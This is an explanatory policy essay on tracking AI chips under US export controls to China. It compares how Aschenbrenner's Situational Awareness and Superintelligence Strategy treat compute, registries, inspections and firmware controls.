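# Chip tracking in United States strategies for AI dominance over China

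## What chip tracking is and why a strategy of staying ahead needs it

Chip tracking is any means of knowing where AI chips are after their sale. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for training and running large AI models. American law forbids companies to sell the most powerful ones to China without a licence, and since 2024 several American plans for staying ahead of China in AI have depended on that restriction. But chips work for years and change hands, often outside the United States. If officials can't tell where the chips went, the restriction controls little beyond the first sale.

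Officials can track a chip by checking paperwork, visiting the data centre that should house it, or running a technical check on the chip itself. The same tools could also enforce a limit on how powerful an AI system anyone, including Americans, may build. The plans do not all include tracking for the same reason.

### Compute and the chips that supply it

A developer trains a large model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting billions of numbers inside it. Compute is the computing power available for training, for answering users afterwards, and for the experiments that lead to the next model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030.

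Better methods keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, puts the rate at a halving roughly every eight months. That might seem to make chips matter less. Egan's answer is that the halving mostly helps those who follow, while each advance at the frontier still takes far more compute than the last. The usual test case is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1 appeared, and did so with much less compute than comparable Western models. Yet DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, named the bans on advanced chips, and not money, as the company's problem. (A chief executive who wants chips has reasons to say so, of course.)

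The R1 episode also helps explain why Washington focuses on chips. Know-how spreads through conversation, published work and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's outputs. Chips must be physically shipped, and as Egan points out, they come from a narrow and specialised supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD is its main American competitor. Both rely on outside factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the United States and a few democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced semiconductors and of many inputs to them, which makes controls possible.

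That description is out of date, since Huawei now produces AI chips in China, but after three years of controls most of China's stock is still of American design. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States. Of China's chips, about 2.7 million would be Nvidia models modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million would come from Huawei. The count leaves out smuggled chips. The research group Epoch AI has added up smuggling allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power).

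### Export controls since October 2022

Export controls forbid selling or passing on listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the first shipment as well as re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

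BIS applied these powers to advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, in a rule that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. The 2022 rule put chips above a performance threshold on the control list. It also covered certain chips made abroad, as Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls* noted. Without that provision, a chip made in Taiwan could have gone to China without falling under the rule. The rule was almost a ban for buyers in China, because sellers needed a licence and BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which made approval unlikely, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

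Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell outside the threshold, and by CSIS's count about 790,000 of them reached China before BIS revised the rule. The October 2023 revision kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed such loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. BIS added further restrictions in 2024 and 2025, including a worldwide licensing framework that the Trump administration declined to enforce.

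The policy began to loosen on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a stronger version of the H100, under an arrangement that pays the United States 25 percent. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes the announcement, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned it into a rule in January. BIS now considers applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount American customers have received, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The presumption of denial still applies to anything more powerful, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and to any H200 that would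 reach China from a third country.

The newest change concerns rented compute. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in another country's data centre even if it could not import them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 provides roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

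The same rule requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had judged the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. Diversion means moving a legally sold chip to an unauthorised place or user.

### One chip from designer to data centre

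An H200 bound for a data centre in Malaysia may have had four owners before anyone switches it on. Nvidia designs the chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes it can take from there. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which put them into complete machines. Still others pass through distributors, a business dominated by a few large firms, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with the data centre itself. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world.

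Officials know the most at the start of this chain. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter files its details electronically, and BIS can see the filing. If the sale needs a licence, BIS also has an application that names the quantity and the end user. Until November 2026, a sale to an ordinary Malaysian buyer needed no licence. Private companies, many of them foreign, hold the invoices and delivery notes from later sales, and BIS sees these only if it asks and the company cooperates.

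BIS therefore has a running total of past shipments, but no list of the chips in a given building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep one either, though data centres with "validated end user" status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Nor does a licence show that chips were delivered. In November 2026 a House committee released records of BIS approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records could not confirm that any had arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries were labelled "Approved, not shipped".

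Legal responsibility also weakens along the same chain. If a reseller sends the H200 on to Shenzhen, Nvidia and the server builder are liable only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. The term is broad. Warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, create a duty to inquire, and a seller may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing end use. But a seller that inquired properly and was deceived has broken no rule.

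Foreign companies and individuals who pass on controlled chips, including resellers, are liable under American law wherever they are, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine them on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment by the Justice Department and usually an extradition. The November 2026 rule also applies this principle to how the chips are used. Morrison Foerster notes that if the Malaysian operator starts renting its chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, the licence requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

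The law therefore applies all the way to a chip's last owner, but the evidence needed to enforce it often doesn't extend that far. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain even though BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and it calls for stronger checks on intermediaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the more general point that the controls assume someone can verify end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing so.

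### Records, inspections and technical checks

Officials can use records to find out who should have a chip. An auditor can draw a random sample of exported chips and check each one's papers, from the licence and invoice to the shipping documents and the warehouse's intake log. The auditor can then investigate any quantity or name that doesn't match. Forged papers and shell companies defeat this method, and Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. They also suggest that BIS create a chip registry, a central record of serial numbers and owners. If the registry also listed declared locations, an official could look up where any chip should be, though it would contain only what owners chose to declare.

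In an end-use check, inspectors visit the data centre, count chips and compare serial numbers with the records, which shows what was there on that day. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too expensive for BIS, which is short of money, to use routinely. Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men with ties to Super Micro filled a facility with non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already on their way to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

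Video inspections cost less than visits in person but are easier to fake. A more unusual proposal would have BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that is secretly in another country would probably arrive late or not at all. The burden on honest owners looks small, because data centres replace failed chips anyway. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia chips a year.

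With technical location checks, the official can estimate where a chip is while it is running. The chip proves its identity with a cryptographic key, and the delay in its reply to a trusted server limits how far away it can be. The check can run every day without anyone travelling. It works only on chips that have power and a network connection, so chips in a crate diverted between the port and the data centre send no reply. A missing reply is ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, in storage or in another country. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose running these checks continuously to flag anomalies and reserving visits for those.

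None of this by itself shows who is using the compute. An H200 that sits in its declared rack in Malaysia but runs workloads for a company in Beijing will pass every location check. Officials need the data centre's customer records to identify the user, which is why the November 2026 rule requires operators and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

### Keeping a lead and capping capability

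America's lead over China in AI can mean either the time by which its AI is ahead or the surplus compute that keeps it ahead. Egan uses the term "chip moat" for the assumption behind American policy that China cannot catch up at the frontier if the United States amasses the best chips and controls where the rest go. Tracking that preserves a lead denies chips to a rival without restricting the tracking country's own use of them.

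Suppose BIS licenses 10,000 chips for a company in Thailand on condition that the chips respond to a weekly location check. One week 2,000 of them don't respond, inspectors find empty racks, and BIS refuses to license any more chips for the company. Meanwhile, an American laboratory running 300,000 of the same chips in Texas reports nothing to BIS and may train any model it likes.

A capability cap limits how powerful an AI system anyone bound by it may build, including whoever wrote the rule. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, and that every large data centre in both countries will register its chips. Inspectors would then visit sites in Texas as well as Inner Mongolia. If a laboratory in Texas started a training run above the limit, the American government would have to stop it.

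BIS's rules have the same aim as the Thai example. The January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions on sales should ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. It does not limit what an American company may build. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, would use much the same measures to make it possible to pause AI development. It proposes export licences, quotas on how many chips a buyer may acquire, cross-checks against a registry and penalties for undeclared use, all under common global safety standards.

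A strategy of staying ahead and a cap use many of the same tools, so the tools do not reveal which one a government is pursuing. The difference is whether the rules ever oblige the government that wrote them to stop. To prepare for an agreement, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips at home and requiring large American compute providers to report where their data centres are. But a government that cares only about its lead might also want to track chips at home, because smugglers can buy them there. The same paper recommends tighter export controls, which would also suit a strategy of staying ahead.

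Avellar and Grunewald expect export enforcement to serve as a trial for later agreements, since both can use the same methods. But a system built to track American chips abroad would hold little information about the far larger stock in the United States, which is what a Chinese negotiator would ask about first.

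## Situational Awareness and the argument for a lead in computing power

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on why the United States must reach superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, well before China does. Aschenbrenner (2024) called for a "healthy lead" of about two years to leave time for safety work. He had belonged to the OpenAI team that studied how to control such systems until the company fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund alongside the essay. The fund bets on chips and power, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) points out that the policies Aschenbrenner recommends would raise the value of many of its holdings.

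### From superintelligence to a two-year lead

Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and be able to do the work of human experts. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies as AI researchers and make a decade of AI progress in about a year, which he calls an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligent systems would go on to work in other fields, including weapons, and make a century's worth of advances in military technology in less than ten years.

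He illustrates what such a gap means in war with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks lost. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compresses decades of development into a few years, a lead of one to three years would be as decisive. He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence, since better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable the missiles.

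Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months might be enough for a decisive military advantage. In a fast intelligence explosion, months could separate roughly human-level systems from far stronger ones, and he suggests that the first of the stronger systems might shut down an older military by hacking alone. He claims only that this is plausible. It is the most speculative step in his argument, and his case against a treaty also depends on it.

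The same speed is also dangerous for whoever is ahead, because nobody knows how to reliably control AI much smarter than people. A developer might therefore have to stop for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move a large share of its compute from making models stronger to making them safe. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If American developers are 24 months ahead and pause for six while China continues at its old pace, they resume 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would leave them four months behind, so they would probably not pause.

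One company can't do this alone, because its American competitors would overtake it. That is one reason Aschenbrenner, in the chapter *IV. The Project*, expects and wants the government to take charge of the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028.

### Why he rejects a treaty now and wants a deal later

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that feared AI would also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. Each side would be tempted by a "breakout", secretly starting a crash programme while the other kept to the treaty, and each would suspect the other of doing so.

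Situational Awareness compares two kinds of nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because both kept thousands of warheads, and a country that cheated by building more would still have faced destruction. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to rebuild a few could threaten everyone else. Situational Awareness argues that an AI treaty would resemble the second case. It cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as an example of disarmament that made a fast-changing situation less stable.

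This reasoning holds only if a few months are decisive and a country can hide its cheating for that long. Aschenbrenner argues for the first at length but says almost nothing about the second. A crash programme needs a great many chips, so inspectors who knew where the chips were might notice it. They might also miss it because, as he says in Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, compute used to answer users' questions is hard to tell apart from compute used to train models. A country could therefore run such a programme inside data centres it had openly declared.

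Situational Awareness proposes making an agreement once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. The agreement would follow the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, with American military power behind it. The offer is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western projects. Superintelligence Strategy, a plan published in 2025, bases a form of deterrence on the threat of such sabotage.

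None of this is a capability cap, because the limit on building superintelligence would not bind the United States. The earlier pause for safety would be voluntary too, so Washington could end it at any time. The Chinese side of the bargain also looks weak, because China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, on Aschenbrenner's account, could already disarm it. He does not explain what would make that promise credible.

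### What he says about chips

Aschenbrenner calls the export controls "a huge deal" and "incredibly prescient", but he doubts that they will keep China out of the race and supports this with calculations about Huawei.

Aschenbrenner estimates that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 in 2024. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made it with a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia had used for its older A100, and it performed about as well as an A100. Nvidia's H100 performed roughly three times as well and sold for $20,000 to $25,000. The performance of one A100 therefore cost a Huawei customer $17,000 and an Nvidia customer about $6,700 to $8,300.

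China's cost disadvantage shrinks further when measured across a whole data centre. Nvidia's profit margin is so large that manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20 percent of a chip's price. Chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing cost China three times as much, the data centre would cost at most about a quarter more. Aschenbrenner thinks China could bear even a tenfold difference in manufacturing costs, which on the same figures would roughly double the cost of the data centre.

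But these calculations cover only the price of Chinese chips, not how many China can make. Paying a quarter more would not help China if it couldn't get enough chips. Aschenbrenner concedes that how many it can make is a "critical open question", and he notes that the chips still relied on Western memory.

He also thinks that chips matter less than electricity. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* contains his forecast for the largest training clusters, a cluster being a set of chips connected to train one model:

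| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 gigawatts |

The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. Chips looked easier to obtain than power. Aschenbrenner estimated that the world would make 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024, almost enough for the 2028 cluster, using probably less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production. Companies waited about a year for chips and much longer for power, land and permits. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so he thought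 it might outbuild the United States.

The same facts can support the conclusion that withholding chips should hurt China. If power limits American clusters and China has plenty of it, then chips are what China lacks. Aschenbrenner does not take this view because he expects 7-nanometre chips to be good enough.

Aschenbrenner worries more about theft than about chip supply. A finished model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a spy who copies it gets the result of the whole investment. Training methods are even easier to steal, since an insider could explain the important ones in an hour's call. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimates that the export controls perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, whereas stealing American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. He therefore calls protecting those secrets "a much bigger deal" than the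 controls. He most fears that China will steal a model able to do AI research just before the intelligence explosion starts. China could then begin its own, and the American lead would vanish.

### What the plan would need from tracking

Aschenbrenner does not propose chip tracking in "The Free World Must Prevail", his chapter on China, or in the chapters on clusters, laboratory security and the government project. His closest proposal is "extreme scrutiny on the entire hardware supply chain", which is meant to protect American data centres from spies.

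*Situational Awareness* argues that AGI clusters should be built in the United States or close democratic allies, at a time when Gulf states were offering American companies money and power to build there. It compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data centre abroad to storing nuclear weapons there. The host government could copy the model weights, seize the chips, or gain influence from the implicit threat of doing so.

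Aschenbrenner gave Patel an example in which a quarter of the compute is in the Gulf and the host governments seize it, leaving America with an advantage of only three to one. Patel asked why the ratio should matter if an intelligence explosion just requires enough automated researchers to get going. Aschenbrenner replied that a country able to run 33 million extremely smart scientists, against America's 100 million, might still build terrible biological weapons.

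Tracking would do little about a seizure of chips, since everybody would already know where they were. It is useful against smuggling through resellers, which also adds to China's compute but which Aschenbrenner does not discuss in these chapters. Building clusters in the United States would make the largest ones easier to guard, but chips sold abroad for other purposes would be as hard to track as before.

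The plan in Situational Awareness also depends on knowing how far behind China is, but the paper does not explain how to find out. A president deciding whether to pause for six months needs to know whether China is two years behind or five months. An estimate of China's compute would help, and tracking could supply part of it by showing how many American chips had gone missing. Tracking would not measure Huawei's output or detect the theft of model weights, which could close the gap even if no chips crossed a border.

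The later deal would need tracking even more, because countries that had promised not to build superintelligence would presumably have to let someone check that they were keeping the promise. Aschenbrenner names the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model but doesn't say what its AI counterpart would inspect or count, or whether its inspectors would be allowed into American data centres.

### The charge that race talk makes the race more likely

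Six weeks after the essay appeared, Deogin (2024) called it dangerous in *Against Aschenbrenner*. Aschenbrenner presents the race as a forecast, but Deogin argues that persuading officials to believe the forecast helps to bring the race about.

The criticism draws on securitisation theory, from the field of international relations. The theory holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority convinces the relevant audience that it threatens survival, which makes extraordinary measures acceptable. Deogin gives the example of a coal plant whose smoke kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but it might well launch a strike in response to a missile that killed five.

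Deogin relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to dangers facing all of humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to climate change. Sears found that they failed when concern for national survival outweighed concern for humanity, as when plans for international control of atomic energy gave way to an arms race. They did better on the ozone hole and, in part, on biological weapons. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that once officials believe survival requires supremacy in AI, they will race even if there is no real competitor.

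Some of the evidence is thin. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity", which shows what Aschenbrenner emphasises but not how the essay affected Washington. Sears has few cases, and rivalry may cause talk of national survival as much as the talk causes rivalry. Aschenbrenner also says that his main claim is descriptive and that the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not.

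Deogin's point about slowing down is harder to answer. Governments that have mobilised for survival do not usually ease off once they are ahead, but using the lead for safety work requires them to. Aschenbrenner himself imagines officials with ambiguous safety results wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He says he isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks private companies would do worse.

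*Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness* describes Aschenbrenner's essay as nationalistic and close to propaganda, though not malicious. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questions the assumptions behind the prediction that AGI will arrive soon. If progress is slower than Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of a few months matters much less, and his objection to a treaty is also weaker.

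### How the forecasts had held up by 2026

Aschenbrenner was right to expect a large AI build-out and, if anything, underestimated it. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put that year's spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion, about $670 billion of it from America's biggest technology companies. Power did become the main constraint in the United States. Dubach reports that the wait for large gas turbines there reached six years.

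Aschenbrenner's hopes for policy did worse. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide licensing framework in May 2025 and later opened H200 sales to China. Dubach counts this as a failed forecast that controls would tighten. That is a little unfair, since Aschenbrenner praises the controls in his chapters on chips and China but doesn't predict their future. The November rule on rented compute has also tightened the controls again since Dubach's last update in August 2026.

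The Gulf clusters went ahead. In November 2025 the administration authorised the export of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN, and a site in the United Arab Emirates is planned to reach five gigawatts. American officials now have to make sure that the chips stay where they are, a problem Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid by building the clusters in the United States.

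The reviewers disagree about Chinese competition. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had the AI model Claude check the essay's claims against evidence available in March 2026. Claude judged most of the specifics about China correct, including those on 7-nanometre chips, power and espionage, but found that Aschenbrenner had missed China's ability to innovate independently and the success of open models, whose weights anyone can download. He had expected open models to lag a couple of years behind. *A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) likewise treats this as his clearest miss.

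Commenters on *How did Leopold do?* doubted that there was an arms race. One wrote that China had yet to produce a capable chip. Another thought China's AI spending was tiny compared with America's. The same commenter observed that Beijing was discouraging or delaying imports of the H200, apparently to help Huawei, whereas a government racing towards AGI would be expected to buy every chip it could get.

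The way China caught up also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's ranking of secrets above chips. Dubach argues that DeepSeek closed much of the gap through published papers and reverse engineering, which tighter security at American laboratories would not have prevented. Chips proved harder to replace, and DeepSeek's chief executive named them as the company's problem. Knowing where chips are is therefore more important to an American lead than Aschenbrenner suggests.

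The United States' lead is far smaller than the one Aschenbrenner wanted to use. Commenting on Harris's review, the scorecard's author put the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen three to six months behind the frontier. A six-month pause would erase that lead.

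## Superintelligence Strategy and the comparison with nuclear material

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get about two years ahead of China. Nine months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would not let this happen. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's project if it sees that the rival is close to superintelligence, because waiting until the rival's intentions were clear would leave it too late to act. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When the paper came out, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares AI training data.

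Their plan also asks for something Aschenbrenner's leaves out. Governments should know where high-end AI chips are, much as they account for enriched uranium.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Since the great powers could all sabotage each other's AI projects, none could count on finishing a bid for dominance. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre.

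A government can only threaten a cluster it knows about, so the scheme works only if large AI projects stay visible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that they mostly will, because the data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a state could not easily put them underground. Under the plan, states would build them far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from one another. The paper also raises the idea of "joint off-switches", which would presumably let more than one government halt a project.

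Deterrence does not work on terrorists, who have no data centres to lose. The second part of the plan, nonproliferation, therefore aims to keep dangerous AI away from them. It covers the security of chips (which Superintelligence Strategy calls compute security), model weights, and AI products that might help someone make a weapon. These three kinds of security depend on each other. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a group that has downloaded or stolen a capable model may need only a few machines. Tracking chips does little against such a group unless the weights are also secure.

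The third part, competitiveness, is about national strength. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States make high-end AI chips at home, because a crisis over Taiwan could cut off the supply. It also recommends military drones and easier immigration for AI scientists.

### From the licence to the scrapyard

Under the plan, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that records each chip, its recipient and any resale. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 H200s and sells 500 of them to a company in Jakarta a year later. BIS may know about the original purchase, but today it would probably learn of the resale only by asking. The proposed licence would also record the resale, so an inspector in Malaysia would know to look for 4,500 chips and an inspector in Jakarta would know to look for 500.

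Smugglers will not report their sales, so the records are useful against them only if someone compares the records with the chips in the building. Superintelligence Strategy therefore also recommends more inspections, along with larger penalties. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras, which show whether anyone has opened, moved or interfered with them, would watch the data centre around the clock. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already leave sealed cameras at nuclear sites for the same purpose.

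Continuous filming would make some known tricks harder. In the Super Micro case, a camera running since installation might have recorded the alleged swap of real servers for replicas. But it would not have shown what the real servers were computing, and filming would not cover undeclared data centres.

Superintelligence Strategy also requires verified decommissioning, in which someone confirms that obsolete or inoperable chips are out of use. Otherwise, an owner could report 400 working chips as broken and sell them, and the records would show nothing wrong. Failure rates offer a rough check on such reports. One American supercomputing centre reported an annual failure rate of 0.45 percent. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, so a report of 400 would justify an inspection.

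An appendix to the plan suggests judging compute security by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown. That is a sensible measure, although it depends on knowing how many of these chips exist. Nvidia could supply the number for its own products, and Huawei would have to supply it for chips made in China.

### What firmware could add

Firmware is the basic software stored on a chip that controls how it operates. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use it to make chips report their location, to require periodic authorisation, to restrict networking, or to disable the chips. Hendrycks's commentary on the plan, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), points out that some of these features need only a firmware update, not an expensive redesign. An update can also reach chips already in use, though the owner of a smuggled chip has a strong incentive not to install it.

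With location reporting, officials can estimate roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a server, but the owner can still use the chip freely. This may be enough to preserve a lead, since BIS can respond to a missing chip by refusing the next shipment.

Periodic authorisation goes further than location checks because a chip keeps working only if it regularly receives a new, cryptographically signed permission, say once a month. Officials would have less need to find out why a chip had stopped answering location checks, since it would soon stop working without a new permission. The system also gives great power to whoever signs the permissions. They could withhold them from a laboratory in Texas as well as from a smuggler in Shenzhen, if the laboratory's chips have the feature.

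Restricting a chip's networking means limiting which other chips it can exchange data with. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly. Answering users' questions doesn't, because a company can run many copies of the model, each on a small group of chips. If firmware limited groups to 500 chips, the company could still serve millions of customers, but training a frontier model would become slow and awkward. Inspectors would not have to read the company's code to enforce the limit.

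This feature is the closest in the plan to a capability cap. The United States could also use it to stay ahead by applying the restriction only to exported chips.

Disabling a chip is simpler. It could shut down when it detects it has left its permitted country, or when someone sends a command. The pending Chip Security Act rules out such kill switches, which leaves location reporting as the least contentious feature on the list. The other three features control what an owner can do with a chip, which is more than is needed to locate it. Whether they would also cap American AI depends on who holds the keys and whether American data centres have to accept the same firmware.

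All of these features share the weakness that the owner has the chip. A skilled team with enough time may find a way round the firmware, and a state can afford to try on many chips, though a terrorist group probably can't. Hendrycks makes a similar distinction about model weights. He thinks securing them against terrorists and insiders is much easier than securing them against a superpower, and arguably more important. One reader of his commentary doubted that security would stay at the level in between, because defences good enough to stop terrorists and insiders tend to grow into defences good enough to stop a superpower.

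Controls might also disable an honest customer's chips, such as a hospital's, if the authorisation server went down or someone stole its signing key. Foreign governments would have to consider that Washington could use the same mechanism against them in a dispute.

### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Others besides Hendrycks and colleagues have compared chips to nuclear material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, finds several proposals that treat the chip supply chain much as governments treat fissile material, including Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the October 2022 export controls as the start of a de facto nonproliferation regime for chips.

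The comparison works best at the point of production. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and few organisations can make either. A frontier model needs advanced chips, which are also hard to make and come mostly from TSMC's factories. Chips and nuclear material are both physical objects that have to be shipped and that inspectors can count. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes what success nuclear controls have had to this dependence on a physical bottleneck. It adds that the controls still took decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and sometimes military confrontation.

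An inspector can also tell what uranium is suited for by measuring the enrichment of a sample. Most power reactors use uranium in which 3 to 5 percent of the atoms are the fissile isotope uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. A chip, by contrast, can be used both to draft emails and to help design a cyberweapon, and examining it will not reveal how it was used. Another reader of Hendrycks's commentary observed that there is no easy way to prove that an AI project is the equivalent of a civilian reactor.

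The quantities also differ. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough that it cannot rule out the possibility of a bomb. Chips have no equivalent threshold, and there are millions of them, nearly all in civilian use. CSIS projected that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025. A registry that correctly located 99 percent of them would still leave 143,000 unaccounted for. That is more than Aschenbrenner expected in the largest training cluster of 2024, though many of the missing chips would be weaker than an H100.

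That is less serious than it sounds, because scattered chips are of little use for training until someone collects them in one place and supplies the power. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. A terrorist group would struggle to obtain that much power unnoticed, but a government would not. The number of chips is therefore a smaller problem for the plan's stated purpose than for keeping chips from China.

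Stolen uranium-235 stays dangerous more or less forever, because its half-life is about 700 million years. Chips eventually fail, and each new generation makes older ones less competitive. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, officials can worry less about a batch of H100s that went missing in 2023, since those chips will be too outdated to give anyone the lead in AI in 2030.

But the compute needed to reach a given ability also falls, by half roughly every eight months on Egan's estimate. An ability that takes 64,000 chips today would take about 1,000 of the same chips in four years. A government trying to keep that ability from terrorists would therefore have to care more about old chips over time and track smaller and smaller groups of them. The plan would need a falling threshold, but the comparison with uranium suggests a fixed one.

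Distance matters as well. Nobody can use uranium in another country by logging in, as customers do with rented chips.

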